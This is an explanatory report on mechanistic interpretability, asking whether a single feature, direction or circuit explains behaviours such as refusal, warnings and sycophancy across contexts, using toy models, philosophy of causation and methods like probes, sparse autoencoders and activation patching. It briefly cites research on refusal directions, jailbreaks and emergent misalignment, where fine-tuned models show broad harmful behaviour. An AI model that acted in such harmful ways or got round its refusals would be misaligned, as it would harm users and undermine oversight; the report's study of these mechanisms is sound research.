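# Can a single feature or circuit explain AI model behaviour that varies across contexts?

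## What does it mean to explain varying behaviour by one internal cause?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains the behaviour of neural networks by the computations inside them. Much of it concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots. Many studies report that a single internal feature, direction or circuit is responsible for a behaviour such as refusing a request, lying or flattering the user. But these behaviours vary with context. A model may refuse a request in one wording and grant it in another, or flatter a user's poem and correct the same user's arithmetic.

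A single-cause (or unifactorial) account explains a behaviour by the same internal feature, direction or circuit in every context where the behaviour occurs. A multi-cause (or multifactor) account explains it by several internal causes, which may act separately, together or in different contexts.

The warnings that chatbots attach to advice are an everyday example of behaviour that varies across contexts. If a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner, the chatbot will probably recommend seeing a doctor. If a character in a short story asks the same question, the recommendation may shrink to half a sentence. If the user asks about breaking a lease, the chatbot recommends a lawyer instead. People would call all three replies warnings, but that doesn't show whether a single mechanism in the model produces them.

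### Streams, directions, features and circuits

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token an initial vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors, and the model uses the result to compute how likely each possible next token is.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer's layers as reading from and writing to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. A layer reads by taking a linear projection of the stream, computes something, and writes by adding the result back in. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Layers pass information to one another through the stream, which does no processing of its own.

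Attention layers consist of heads, which move information from the residual stream of one token to the stream of another. In the ibuprofen example, a head could carry the fact that the user asked for a story to the tokens where the reply begins. MLP layers, which alternate with the attention layers, process each token's vector separately. The stream of a large model can have tens of thousands of dimensions, while a head often works with 64 or 128, so heads can write to different parts of the space without interfering with one another. Information that one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

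The numbers that a network computes at any such point are its activations. A single coordinate of the residual stream need not mean anything by itself because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore often look for directions, which are vectors in activation space, and treat how far an activation extends along a direction as the strength of some property. Suppose the stream had only two dimensions and the direction (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1, stood for risk. An activation of (1, 3) would then have a reading of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3 along that direction. To remove the direction, one subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (−0.8, 0.6), with a reading of zero. This is a form of ablation, which means removing or neutralising part of a model to see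 what changes. Steering means adding a multiple of the direction while the model runs.

Researchers use the word "feature" loosely. In this report, it means a property that a model represents internally, which researchers may identify with a neuron, a direction, or a unit of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few units from a large dictionary. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, define a feature more abstractly as a subspace, which may take several directions to span, and leave open whether any given subspace means something to people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles because researchers posit both, unseen, to explain what they can observe. A circuit is a larger structure,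 a subset of the model's components and connections that a researcher hypothesises carries out a task. Researchers extract features and circuits by comparing activations, training classifiers on them, or editing the model as it runs.

### Three models with the same warnings

Let w be the strength of the warning in a reply and f the reading along a risk direction. Let g be a signal for framing, equal to 1 when the user asks plainly and 0.5 inside a story, and let k be a separate feature for legal exposure. Three imaginary models compute the warning differently:

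- Model A: w = 2f.
- Model B: w = 2fg.
- Model C: w = 2f on medical prompts and w = 2k on legal prompts.

| Prompt | Warning w | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, asked plainly | 6 | f = 3 | f = 3, g = 1 | f = 3 |
| Medical, in a story | 3 | f = 1.5 | f = 3, g = 0.5 | f = 1.5 |
| Legal, asked plainly | 4 | f = 2 | f = 2, g = 1 | k = 2 |
| Legal, in a story | 2 | f = 1 | f = 2, g = 0.5 | k = 1 |

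No one could tell these models apart by their replies to the four prompts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that produces the same outputs as a model from one whose steps match the model's internal steps. The formula w = 2f illustrates the difference because, with suitable values for f, it reproduces every warning in the table but describes the internal steps of only one model.

In model A, a single cause determines the strength of every warning, even though the strongest is three times the weakest. Variation in a behaviour is therefore not evidence against a single-cause account, because the behaviour will vary when its cause does. The account does not explain why earlier layers, which compute f from the text, arrive at 3 for a plain question and 1.5 for a story, and that explanation may be complicated.

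Model B contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of one cause depends on whether, or how strongly, another is present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* defines the effect of changing a cause as the difference between the outcomes at two values an experimenter might set, in stated background circumstances. Those circumstances must be stated when causes interact. Lowering f from 3 to 2 weakens the warning by 2 when the user asks plainly but by only 1 inside a story, so the effect of f has no single size.

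Setting f to zero removes the warning on all four prompts in models A and B. In B, this happens because g has nothing left to multiply. In model C, the warning disappears on the medical prompts but stays at 4 and 2 on the legal ones. A researcher who had tested only medical prompts would have seen the warning disappear in every model and might have concluded that f was the cause of warnings in general. Observing f without changing it would not help either. If the risk direction in model C also happened to have values of 2 and 1 on the legal prompts, though no later layer used it there, it would track the warnings perfectly on all four prompts but cause them only on the two medical ones. Removing f also cannot distinguish A from B, which requires experiments that vary f and g independently.

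### Four possible answers

When someone asks whether one internal cause explains a behaviour across contexts, the answer can take four forms.

- One cause with varying input. The mechanism is the same everywhere, and prompts differ in how strongly they activate it, as in model A.
- One cause gated by others. The same cause operates everywhere, but other signals set how much of it reaches the output, as g does in model B.
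- A shared core with context-specific additions. Part of the mechanism serves every context and further parts join it in some of them. Let w be 2f + m on medical prompts and 2f + n on legal ones, with f = 1, m = 4 and n = 2. The warnings are again 6 and 4, and removing f leaves 4 and 2: weaker in both contexts and absent in neither.
- Separate mechanisms under one label. The contexts have only the name of the behaviour in common, as in model C.

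How these answers differ depends on what counts as a single thing. If f and g together count as one circuit, model B has a single cause. A more contrived definition makes model C look just like model A. If r is defined as f on medical prompts and k on legal ones, the warning is 2r everywhere.

Grouping of this kind is often legitimate. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give conditions under which a variable in a simple description can stand for several parts of a network. In one of their examples, a variable in a small logic circuit represents whether two hidden units in a neural network are equal. The grouping is acceptable because interventions on the network have the results the circuit predicts. They also warn that lax rules for grouping allow too many claims about what a network represents.

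The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) objects to the view that the separate carcinogens in smoke explain lung cancer more deeply than smoking does, because any one carcinogen makes a difference to only a narrow subset of cases, whereas smoking makes a difference to all or most. Smoking, the coarser cause, is the better explanation here, partly because a person can remove all the carcinogens at once by giving up cigarettes. No single intervention sets the invented variable r to zero, since one must remove f on some prompts and k on others. If an earlier layer turned out to compute a general representation of risk that fed both f and k, removing that representation would set r to zero, and model C would be a case of model A one step further back.

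### Affecting a behaviour, being required for it, explaining it

A component can affect a behaviour, and even be required for it, without explaining when and how the behaviour occurs. In model B, f affects the warning and the warning requires it. But f is 3 whether the user asks the medical question plainly or a character asks it in a story, while the warning falls from 6 in the plain case to 3 in the story. That difference is due to g, so studying f alone would not reveal its cause.

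Joshi and colleagues use refusal to show how much evidence each kind of claim needs. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse, that supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that supports the claim that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that it will behave the same way against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Steering likewise identifies only what they call a control handle, a direction that changes the behaviour but may mix several concepts or exploit a route that the model does not normally use.

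It is hard to establish whether a behaviour requires a component, because networks may contain backups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem in genetics. One group of genes produces a trait, but if a geneticist inactivates it, a second group that had been idle switches on and produces the same trait. To see the first group's effect, the geneticist has to keep the second inactive while varying the first. With a language model, an experimenter can rerun the identical prompt with a component removed, which is not possible in medicine, but the result still depends on which other components the experimenter holds fixed and which can respond.

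In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supported. The stronger reading typically came from verbs such as "encodes" and phrases such as "the circuit". They attribute the problem to an immature vocabulary rather than unreliable findings. Because they inferred the strength of each claim from its wording, the figure reflects how the papers can be read more than what their authors believed.

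### Causes that need company, and causes that travel

Philosophers faced the same difficulty long before neural networks existed. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, imagines experts who conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, since the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or if there had been a sprinkler in the right place. The experts mean that the short circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions sufficient to start a fire, and that no other sufficient set was present on that occasion. Mackie calls such a factor an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

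Mackie writes the pattern as (AX or Y), where A and X together bring about the result and Y covers every other way of bringing it about. In simpler cases X, Y or both drop out, and he then calls A "at least" an INUS condition. If a warning counts as present whenever w is above zero, the toy models fit his scheme exactly. In model A the formula is just A, since f alone is necessary and sufficient. In model B it is AX, with the framing signal as X. In model C it is the full (AX or Y), where AX is f with a medical prompt and Y is k with a legal one. The claim "f causes the warning" can therefore be true in all three models, so a researcher who establishes it still doesn't know which model is right.

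Mackie adds that a causal question is incomplete until we specify which cases are being compared. Someone who asks what causes influenza may want to know what separates people who catch it from everyone else, or only from other people exposed to the virus. Mackie calls the range of cases the causal field. In model B, if the field is a set of different questions that users ask plainly, f causes the differences in behaviour, because g never changes. If the field is instead the plain and fictional versions of one question, f stays constant and g is the cause. Two research groups using different prompts could therefore report different causes of the same behaviour and both be right about the prompts they used.

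The philosopher of science James Woodward argues that an explanatory generalisation must be invariant, which he defines in *Law and Explanation in Biology* (2001) as continuing to hold under some range of interventions. An intervention on a cause is a change that can influence the effect only through that cause. A barometer reading is correlated with a storm across many weather conditions, but moving the needle by hand does not cause a storm, so even a stable correlation does not explain the storm. The idle readings of f on legal prompts in model C are the same kind of correlation.

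Invariance comes in degrees. A spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, but only up to a point, while Newton's law of gravitation holds across a much wider range of changes. A relationship can also hold across changes in background conditions, which Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, calls stability. The link between smoking and lung cancer, for example, holds across different diets and environments. The rule w = 2f is stable across all four prompts in model A. In model B it holds when users ask plainly but fails inside stories, where the warning equals f. In model C it fails on legal prompts, because changing f there has no effect.

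A rule with a narrow range can sometimes be replaced by a deeper one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Galileo's law of falling bodies with Newton's, which we can also use to work out how the fall would differ if the Earth had another mass or the body started from a great height. Replacing 2f by 2fg in model B is a similar improvement, because we can then work out what would happen if the framing were different. Joining Galileo's law to Boyle's law about gases covers more cases, but we learn nothing new about falling bodies or gases. The two-part rule for model C is a conjunction of this kind. It is true and covers every prompt in the table, but the half about k adds nothing to our understanding of medical warnings.

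No one can check a causal claim against every possible background, so people have to choose which ones to consider. Knobe, in *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, gives the example of Samantha, who lives in a racist society that denies schooling to people with dark skin. Changing her genes would change whether she can read, and in that minimal sense her genes cause her illiteracy. Most people resist saying so because the connection would vanish in a society without racism, and they think of that society even if they consider it very unlikely. Woodward replies that whether a relationship survives a given change is an objective matter, while people's values influence which changes they attend to. Whether w = 2f holds on legal prompts is likewise a fact about the model, but how much a failure there matters depends on whether anyone will ask the model legal questions.

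## How do interpretability methods arrive at a single feature, direction or circuit?

The toy models of warnings came with f, g and k already labelled. In a real language model, researchers have to find such quantities among thousands of dimensions and tens of thousands of connections. They usually collect examples where the model shows the behaviour and examples where it does not, run the model on both sets and compare the activations. Each of the common methods at some step reduces many examples or candidates to one answer, whether the model has one mechanism or several.

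### Averages and probes

The simplest method takes the difference in means. If h is the activation at a chosen layer and token, the direction is

w = (mean of h with the behaviour) − (mean of h without it).

Steering replaces an activation h with h + αw, where w is the direction and α is a chosen strength. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for directions that separate true statements from false ones by taking the difference between the mean activations for each group. They found that this method identified such directions better than other linear probes did.

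The formula gives a different vector for every layer and token position, so researchers have to choose one. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) computes a candidate at every layer and at each token position after the user's instruction, and keeps the one that performs best on a validation set. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) computes a vector for altruism at each of the 28 layers of the open model Qwen 2.5-7B, but focuses on layer 20, where steering had stable, easily interpreted effects.

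Averaging reduces all the examples to one vector before anyone chooses a layer. This is harmless if the model encodes the behaviour consistently, because the difference between the averages then approximates a direction for that behaviour (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*).

If a model represents a behaviour along different directions in different examples, the difference in means can match none of them. Suppose activations have two dimensions and equal (0, 0) when the behaviour is absent. When it is present, they equal (1, 0) in half of the examples and (0, 1) in the other half. Subtracting the mean activation without the behaviour from the mean with it gives (0.5, 0.5). No example of the behaviour lies along this direction, and its cosine similarity with each of the two real directions is 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

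The averaged vector would still perform well. It detects the behaviour perfectly, because the product of w and h is 0.5 on every example with the behaviour and 0 on every example without it. Adding 2w, which is (1, 1), gives each subgroup its own full direction, plus a component that only the other subgroup uses. Ablation might not remove the behaviour. Removing the averaged direction from (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), which still has half of its original reading along (1, 0). Whether the behaviour survives depends on how strong a reading the later layers need.

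A linear probe learns its direction by trial and error. It predicts the probability of the behaviour as

p = sigmoid(w · h),

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w to make the average of −log p as small as possible on examples with the behaviour, and likewise −log(1 − p) on the rest. The answer is single because the researcher asked for one w. In the example above the two subgroups are symmetrical, so the probe would settle on the same diagonal as the difference in means.

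The difference in means and a probe give different directions when several coordinates of the activations share noise. Let s be 1 when the behaviour is present and 0 otherwise, let n be random noise, and let the activation be (s + n, n). The noise averages out of the difference in means, which is (1, 0). A probe detects the behaviour better with (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels the noise and leaves s. This direction is ideal for detection but worse than (1, 0) for steering, because adding it also lowers the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with the behaviour.

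### Picking a latent

The units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are called latents. Their values z and the rebuilt activation ĥ are

z = σ(hW_enc + b_enc), ĥ = zW_dec + b_dec.

Here σ sets most latents to zero, and training sets the matrices W and the offsets b. Each latent has a row of W_dec, a direction that researchers can use for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, prefer these rows to the encoder's weights as a representation of the feature because, as with probes, weights that detect something well may also reflect other things.

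Training an SAE requires no labels, so nobody knows in advance which latents go with refusal or flattery. One way to find them is to score each latent i by how much more often it fires with the behaviour:

C(i) = (share of examples with the behaviour on which i fires) − (share of examples without it on which i fires).

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, ranked latents for refusal by contrasting prompts from a safety benchmark with neutral text. They kept the top 300 from dictionaries of 16,384 to 131,072 latents, then discarded those whose directions barely changed the model's output. The second step is needed because the safety prompts differ from neutral text in subject as well as in how the model responds to them.

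*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compared a model before and after fine-tuning to study emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. It ranked 2.1 million latents by the rise in their mean activation over 44 test prompts, averaged over nine fine-tuned models, and kept the top 1,000. It then steered with each of these and kept the ten that controlled the behaviour most strongly. In one comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) selected the single latent with the highest AUROC for each concept. AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

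A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces many latents, and researchers arrive at a single one by ranking them and keeping the top one. Suppose latent P fires on every medical warning and no legal ones, Q fires on every legal warning and no medical ones, and R fires on 60% of each. None of them fires when there is no warning. If half the warnings are medical and half are legal, and each latent is scored by the share of warnings it fires on, P and Q each score 0.5 and R scores 0.6. A researcher would then report R, which misses 40% of the warnings, although P and Q together cover them all.

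Latents further down the list may also work. When Khan and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B with 100 selected latents from one layer, one at a time, 88 of them raised the refusal rate by at least ten percentage points at some tested strength. In Llama-3.1-8B, all 300 did. Reporting only the first latent would have left out hundreds of others that also raised refusals. However, neither of the study's two controls involved steering with random latents, so some of these latents may raise refusals only because strong steering in any of many directions does.

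A long list of latents is not good evidence of many mechanisms either, because SAEs often split one concept among several similar latents. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) found in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* that some of these latents rank low even though they closely resemble a probe's direction for the behaviour. In one experiment, they kept the 50 top-ranked latents and drew another 50 at random from the next 100. Some of the 32 sets they made this way steered better than the top 100 latents.

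Scores based on when a latent fires also don't measure its effect on the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish latents that fire when a concept appears in the text from latents that make the model write about it. The first kind steers rather poorly, even when it looks relevant. Their method selects latents by their effect on the output, but it still steers with one latent at a time, and they leave open how several would combine.

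### From patching to circuits

Activation patching tests components by changing them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the procedure with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
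3. Record how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

The effect of a component is how much patching it changes a measure of the behaviour, such as the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda use "noising" for replacing normal activations with ones from the altered prompt, which shows which components the behaviour depends on. Denoising puts normal activations into a run on the altered prompt and shows which components are enough to restore the behaviour.

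The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Swapping landmarks reveals components that process the landmark, but not those that recognise a question about location, since both prompts ask one. What the prompts share acts as what Mackie calls a causal field, and Heimersheim and Nanda accordingly limit any result to the kind of prompts used to obtain it.

Patching one component at a time can also make two causes look like one. In another of their examples, components A and B both feed C, and C is active if either of them is. Noising A or B alone changes nothing because the other still activates C, so only C shows an effect. An experimenter who stopped there would report C as the only cause and miss that either A or B can activate it. Denoising finds all three, but it would miss A and B if C needed both, because restoring either one alone would do nothing.

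To find a circuit, researchers must also test each connection, or edge. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the model's output and works backwards. At each edge, it substitutes the activation from an altered prompt and measures the KL divergence, which is how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from the original ones. If the change is below a threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), ACDC rediscovered circuits for two tasks, one of which is to complete a span of years with a later year.

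ACDC deletes edges permanently, so it can miss alternative routes to the same behaviour. Suppose either A or B is enough to activate C. ACDC can delete whichever it tests first of the edges from A to C and from B to C, because the other still carries the behaviour. It must then keep the remaining edge. The resulting circuit contains only one of the two routes, and the order of testing determines which one.

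ACDC is also slow, since it runs the model again for each edge, and GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 of them by the count of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL,

where zᵤ is the output of u on the normal prompt, z′ᵤ its output on the altered one, and ∇ᵥL the slope of the loss L, a measure of error, with respect to the input of v. If the activation were a single number that rose from 2 to 5, and the loss rose by 0.4 per unit, the estimated effect would be 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, then sort the edges by the size of their scores and keep the top k.

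The estimate fails where the slope at the normal prompt is flat but the loss changes further along. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the slope over m blends of the two prompts, a method they call EAP-IG:

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m.

Here x and x′ are the vectors representing the normal and the altered prompt, and m = 5 is enough in practice. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of EAP-IG has the best average score on MIB, a benchmark for circuit discovery. It adds that, although these methods differ, researchers typically use each one to produce a single subgraph for a behaviour.

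### How averaging merges circuits

EAP and EAP-IG give each edge e a score s(e; xᵢ) on each prompt xᵢ. To get a circuit for the whole dataset of n prompts, researchers take the mean,

s(e) = (1/n) Σᵢ s(e; xᵢ),

and keep the highest-scoring edges.

Suppose half of the prompts use edge A but not B, and the other half use B but not A. Each edge scores 1 on the prompts that use it and 0 on the rest, so both average 0.5. If the cut-off is 0.3, both enter one circuit, even though no prompt uses both. That circuit will reproduce the model's behaviour on every prompt, because it contains the edge each prompt needs.

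Now suppose that every prompt uses A and B together, with a score of 0.5 for each. The averages are the same, and so is the circuit, even though the first case has separate mechanisms and this one has a single mechanism. Averaging can also remove rare mechanisms from the circuit. An edge that scores 1 on 5% of the prompts and 0 on the rest averages 0.05, so it falls below the cut-off, although those prompts depend on it entirely.

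Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, argue that the usual workflow assumes a single mechanism. A researcher defines a task, builds a dataset to represent it, averages the edge scores and interprets the resulting circuit as the way the model performs the task. No step checks whether the model processes all the examples in the same way, and the procedure can return only one circuit even if it doesn't. Rai and colleagues also obtained merged circuits from real models by mixing two tasks in one dataset.

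Attribution graphs avoid this kind of averaging because each graph describes one prompt. To build one, researchers replace the model's MLP layers with a substitute made of sparse features, which resemble SAE latents, and hold the attention patterns fixed. The direct effect of one feature on another is then a simple product:

effect of feature i on feature j = (activation of i) × (weight from i to j).

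Researchers prune the graph until only the features and links that contribute most to the next token remain, and they often merge features that seem to play similar roles. A single graph can show several routes to the same output. It becomes a single-cause account of a behaviour only when someone generalises from it, and that generalisation rests on one prompt until they have drawn graphs for others.

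### Is the simple answer good enough?

When adding one vector changes a behaviour on new prompts, it shows that a single vector is enough to influence that behaviour. This isn't guaranteed, because a behaviour might depend on so many scattered activations that no single vector could shift it. But there may also be other ways to change the same behaviour, as with the 300 latents in Llama.

One defence of simple methods is that they are a sound first approximation, and that the results of elaborate methods do not yet justify their complexity. Vennemeyer and colleagues defend the difference in means this way, because it has no parameters to train and anyone can read the result as a contrast between two averages. The AxBench experiments of Wu and colleagues give this argument some support. They tested methods on 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. For steering, another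 language model rated how well each reply expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text, and these ratings were combined into a score from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen by highest AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
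| One vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The difference in means detected concepts as well as the probe and steered better than both the probe and the SAE latents. Choosing latents by AUROC greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. Among methods that use the model's internals, the best result also came from a single vector, which Wu and colleagues trained for both detection and steering. Much of the other methods' weakness therefore lay in which vector they found. All of these methods performed much worse than telling the model what to write about.

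Later results are less favourable to the simplest method. Jørgensen and Hansen matched SAE latents to the tags on Stack Exchange posts. For several subjects, these latents steered about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, had in AxBench, where it scored around 0.6. Prompting also scored higher on their tags than in AxBench, so part of the gain may come from easier concepts. Liu and colleagues found that the ordinary difference in means succeeded 60.3% of the time on one task with Gemma-2-2B, marginally ahead of every SAE method. When they steered the sentiment of Llama-2-7B's replies, it succeeded 45.0% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the best set of latents.

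AxBench also provides limited evidence about behaviour that varies across contexts. Its concepts come from automatic labels for SAE latents, which Wu and colleagues describe as skewed towards individual tokens. A single vector can more easily make a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge than account for its flattery in both poetry and arithmetic.

None of the formulas requires pooling all the examples. In the two-dimensional example, taking the difference in means separately for each subgroup gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0, which shows that the subgroups don't share a direction. Vennemeyer and colleagues compute separate directions for different kinds of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Rai and colleagues group prompts by their edge scores before averaging. This helps when no one knows the subgroups in advance, but the resulting groups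 are only hypotheses about where the mechanisms differ.

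## Which tests show whether one cause is enough?

A direction, latent or circuit that a search finds is only a candidate cause of a behaviour, so researchers test it by intervening on it. Ablation shows whether the behaviour requires the candidate, and steering shows whether the candidate is enough to produce the behaviour. Neither result shows whether the same holds in other contexts, so researchers also need tests that compare contexts, individual inputs and combinations of causes.

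### Taking a cause out and putting it in

Toy model C still gives warnings on the legal prompts after f is removed, so f cannot be the only cause of its warnings. Removing f on the other prompts does not reveal this, so an experimenter has to repeat the ablation in each domain that the claim covers.

Adding f distinguishes model A from model B. Suppose we start with a prompt on which f is zero, set the framing signal g to zero, and steer f up to 3. Model A gives a warning of 6 because its warning doesn't depend on g. Model B gives no warning because 2 × 3 × 0 = 0. So f is enough to produce a warning in A, but in B it is enough only when g is present.

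"Removing" a component is also less simple than it sounds, because the experimenter has to put some number in its place. The usual choices are zero, the component's average, or its value on another prompt. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all of these on one scale. Suppose a neuron reads 5 on a true statement and 3 on the same statement with a false ending. The position of a replacement value v is

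λ = 2(m − v)/Δ,

where m is the midpoint of the two readings, here 4, and Δ is the reading on the partner statement minus the reading on the original. For the true statement Δ is −2, so λ is 1 at the normal reading, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the reading for the false statement. Setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −4, far beyond its value for a false statement. For the false statement Δ is 2 and the same ablation gives λ = +4, which strengthens the signal for "false" when it was supposed to remove it. The experimenter would see true statements misjudged and false ones judged more firmly, and might conclude that the neuron matters only for true statements. The method alone would have produced that difference between contexts. Replacing the neuron's reading with its average comes close to the midpoint overall, though not for every pair of statements.

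### Scoring a circuit

For circuits, researchers usually run the reverse of an ablation. They keep the circuit, neutralise everything else and measure how much of the behaviour remains:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

Here m measures the behaviour, typically as the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. G is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit working, and ∅ is the baseline with no working circuit, where activations from an altered prompt replace the normal ones. If m is 2.5 for the full model, 0.5 for the baseline and 2.1 for the circuit, faithfulness is (2.1 − 0.5)/(2.5 − 0.5) = 0.8. Faithfulness can exceed 1, for instance when the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. It falls below 0 when the circuit does worse than the baseline.

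High faithfulness does not show that there is one mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B, Rai and colleagues found one circuit for addition and another for entity binding (recalling which object is in which box). The addition circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. When they searched on an equal mix of the two tasks, they found a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on binding, compared with 0.60 for the circuit found on binding alone.

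The score also depends on which connections the test keeps. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

A faithful circuit may leave out causes, as when ACDC keeps only one of two alternative routes. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, therefore also test completeness, by deleting the circuit from the full model and checking whether the behaviour disappears. They show that the smallest faithful circuit needs only one branch where any branch would produce the behaviour, but every branch where all must act together. The smallest complete circuit needs every branch in the first case but only one in the second,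 because deleting one jointly needed branch is enough to stop the behaviour. A circuit can therefore pass one test and fail the other.

### Carrying a cause from one context to another

In an interchange test, the experimenter saves the activation of the proposed cause in one context and pastes it into a run in another. Pasting f = 3 from the plain medical question into the plain legal one raises the warning from 4 to 6 in models A and B but leaves it at 4 in model C. The experimenter needs to run the swap in both directions, because pasting from legal to medical alone could mislead. If the risk direction in C had a value of 2 on the legal prompt without affecting the warning there, pasting that 2 into the medical run would lower the warning from 6 to 4, just as in model A.

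Swapping f's value between framings distinguishes A from B. In A, f is 1.5 inside the story, so replacing it with the 3 from the plain version raises the warning from 3 to 6. In B, f is 3 in both versions and the swap changes nothing, so something other than f must be weakening the warning in the story.

A transfer test does the same for circuits. The researcher finds one circuit in each context, runs both on the second context's prompts and subtracts:

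shortfall = (faithfulness of the second context's own circuit) − (faithfulness of the imported circuit).

Some shortfall in faithfulness will arise by chance. Rai and colleagues resample the test prompts many times to see how much faithfulness varies when nothing else has changed, and count a shortfall as a failure only when it exceeds that variation.

The toy models in this table show what the scores can reveal. In the second row, plain medical warnings are 2f + m and legal ones are 2f + n, with f = 1, m = 4 and n = 2. The third row drops n, so legal warnings use only the shared core.

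| How the model computes warnings | Medical circuit on legal prompts | Legal circuit on medical prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One cause (model A) | 1 | 1 |
| Shared core, additions in both contexts | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Shared core, addition in medical prompts only | 1 | 0.33 |
| Separate mechanisms (model C) | 0 | 0 |

Testing only the medical circuit on legal prompts would not distinguish the third row from the first. When transfer works in only one direction, Rai and colleagues infer either that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap. Model B, whose circuit contains both f and g, would score 1 in both directions, so transfer between domains cannot distinguish it from Model A.

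Separate causes may share a source further back, such as a general representation of risk that feeds both f and k in model C. To call this representation the cause of the warnings, a researcher has to change it and measure the warnings themselves. It isn't enough to show that the representation changes f and k, and that f and k change the warnings. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains why with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but the boulder did not save the hiker, who would have lived without it.

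### One input at a time

Removing f from model C lowers the average warning over the four prompts from 3.75 to 1.5. The warning comes entirely from f on two of these prompts and not at all from f on the other two, but the averages alone make f look like a partial cause that supplies 60% of every warning. Average faithfulness can hide failures in the same way, and an average steering effect can hide inputs on which steering has the opposite effect.

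Joshi and colleagues treat claims about a single input as a separate and more demanding kind of evidence. For example, a researcher might ask whether a certain change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that had got past its refusals. A positive answer applies only to that run unless there is also an account of how the model's parts depend on one another. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable at present, whereas Mueller regards them as easy to test in neural networks, where the experimenter controls every connection. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because rerunning a prompt is easy but the researcher still has to specify which other parts stay fixed.

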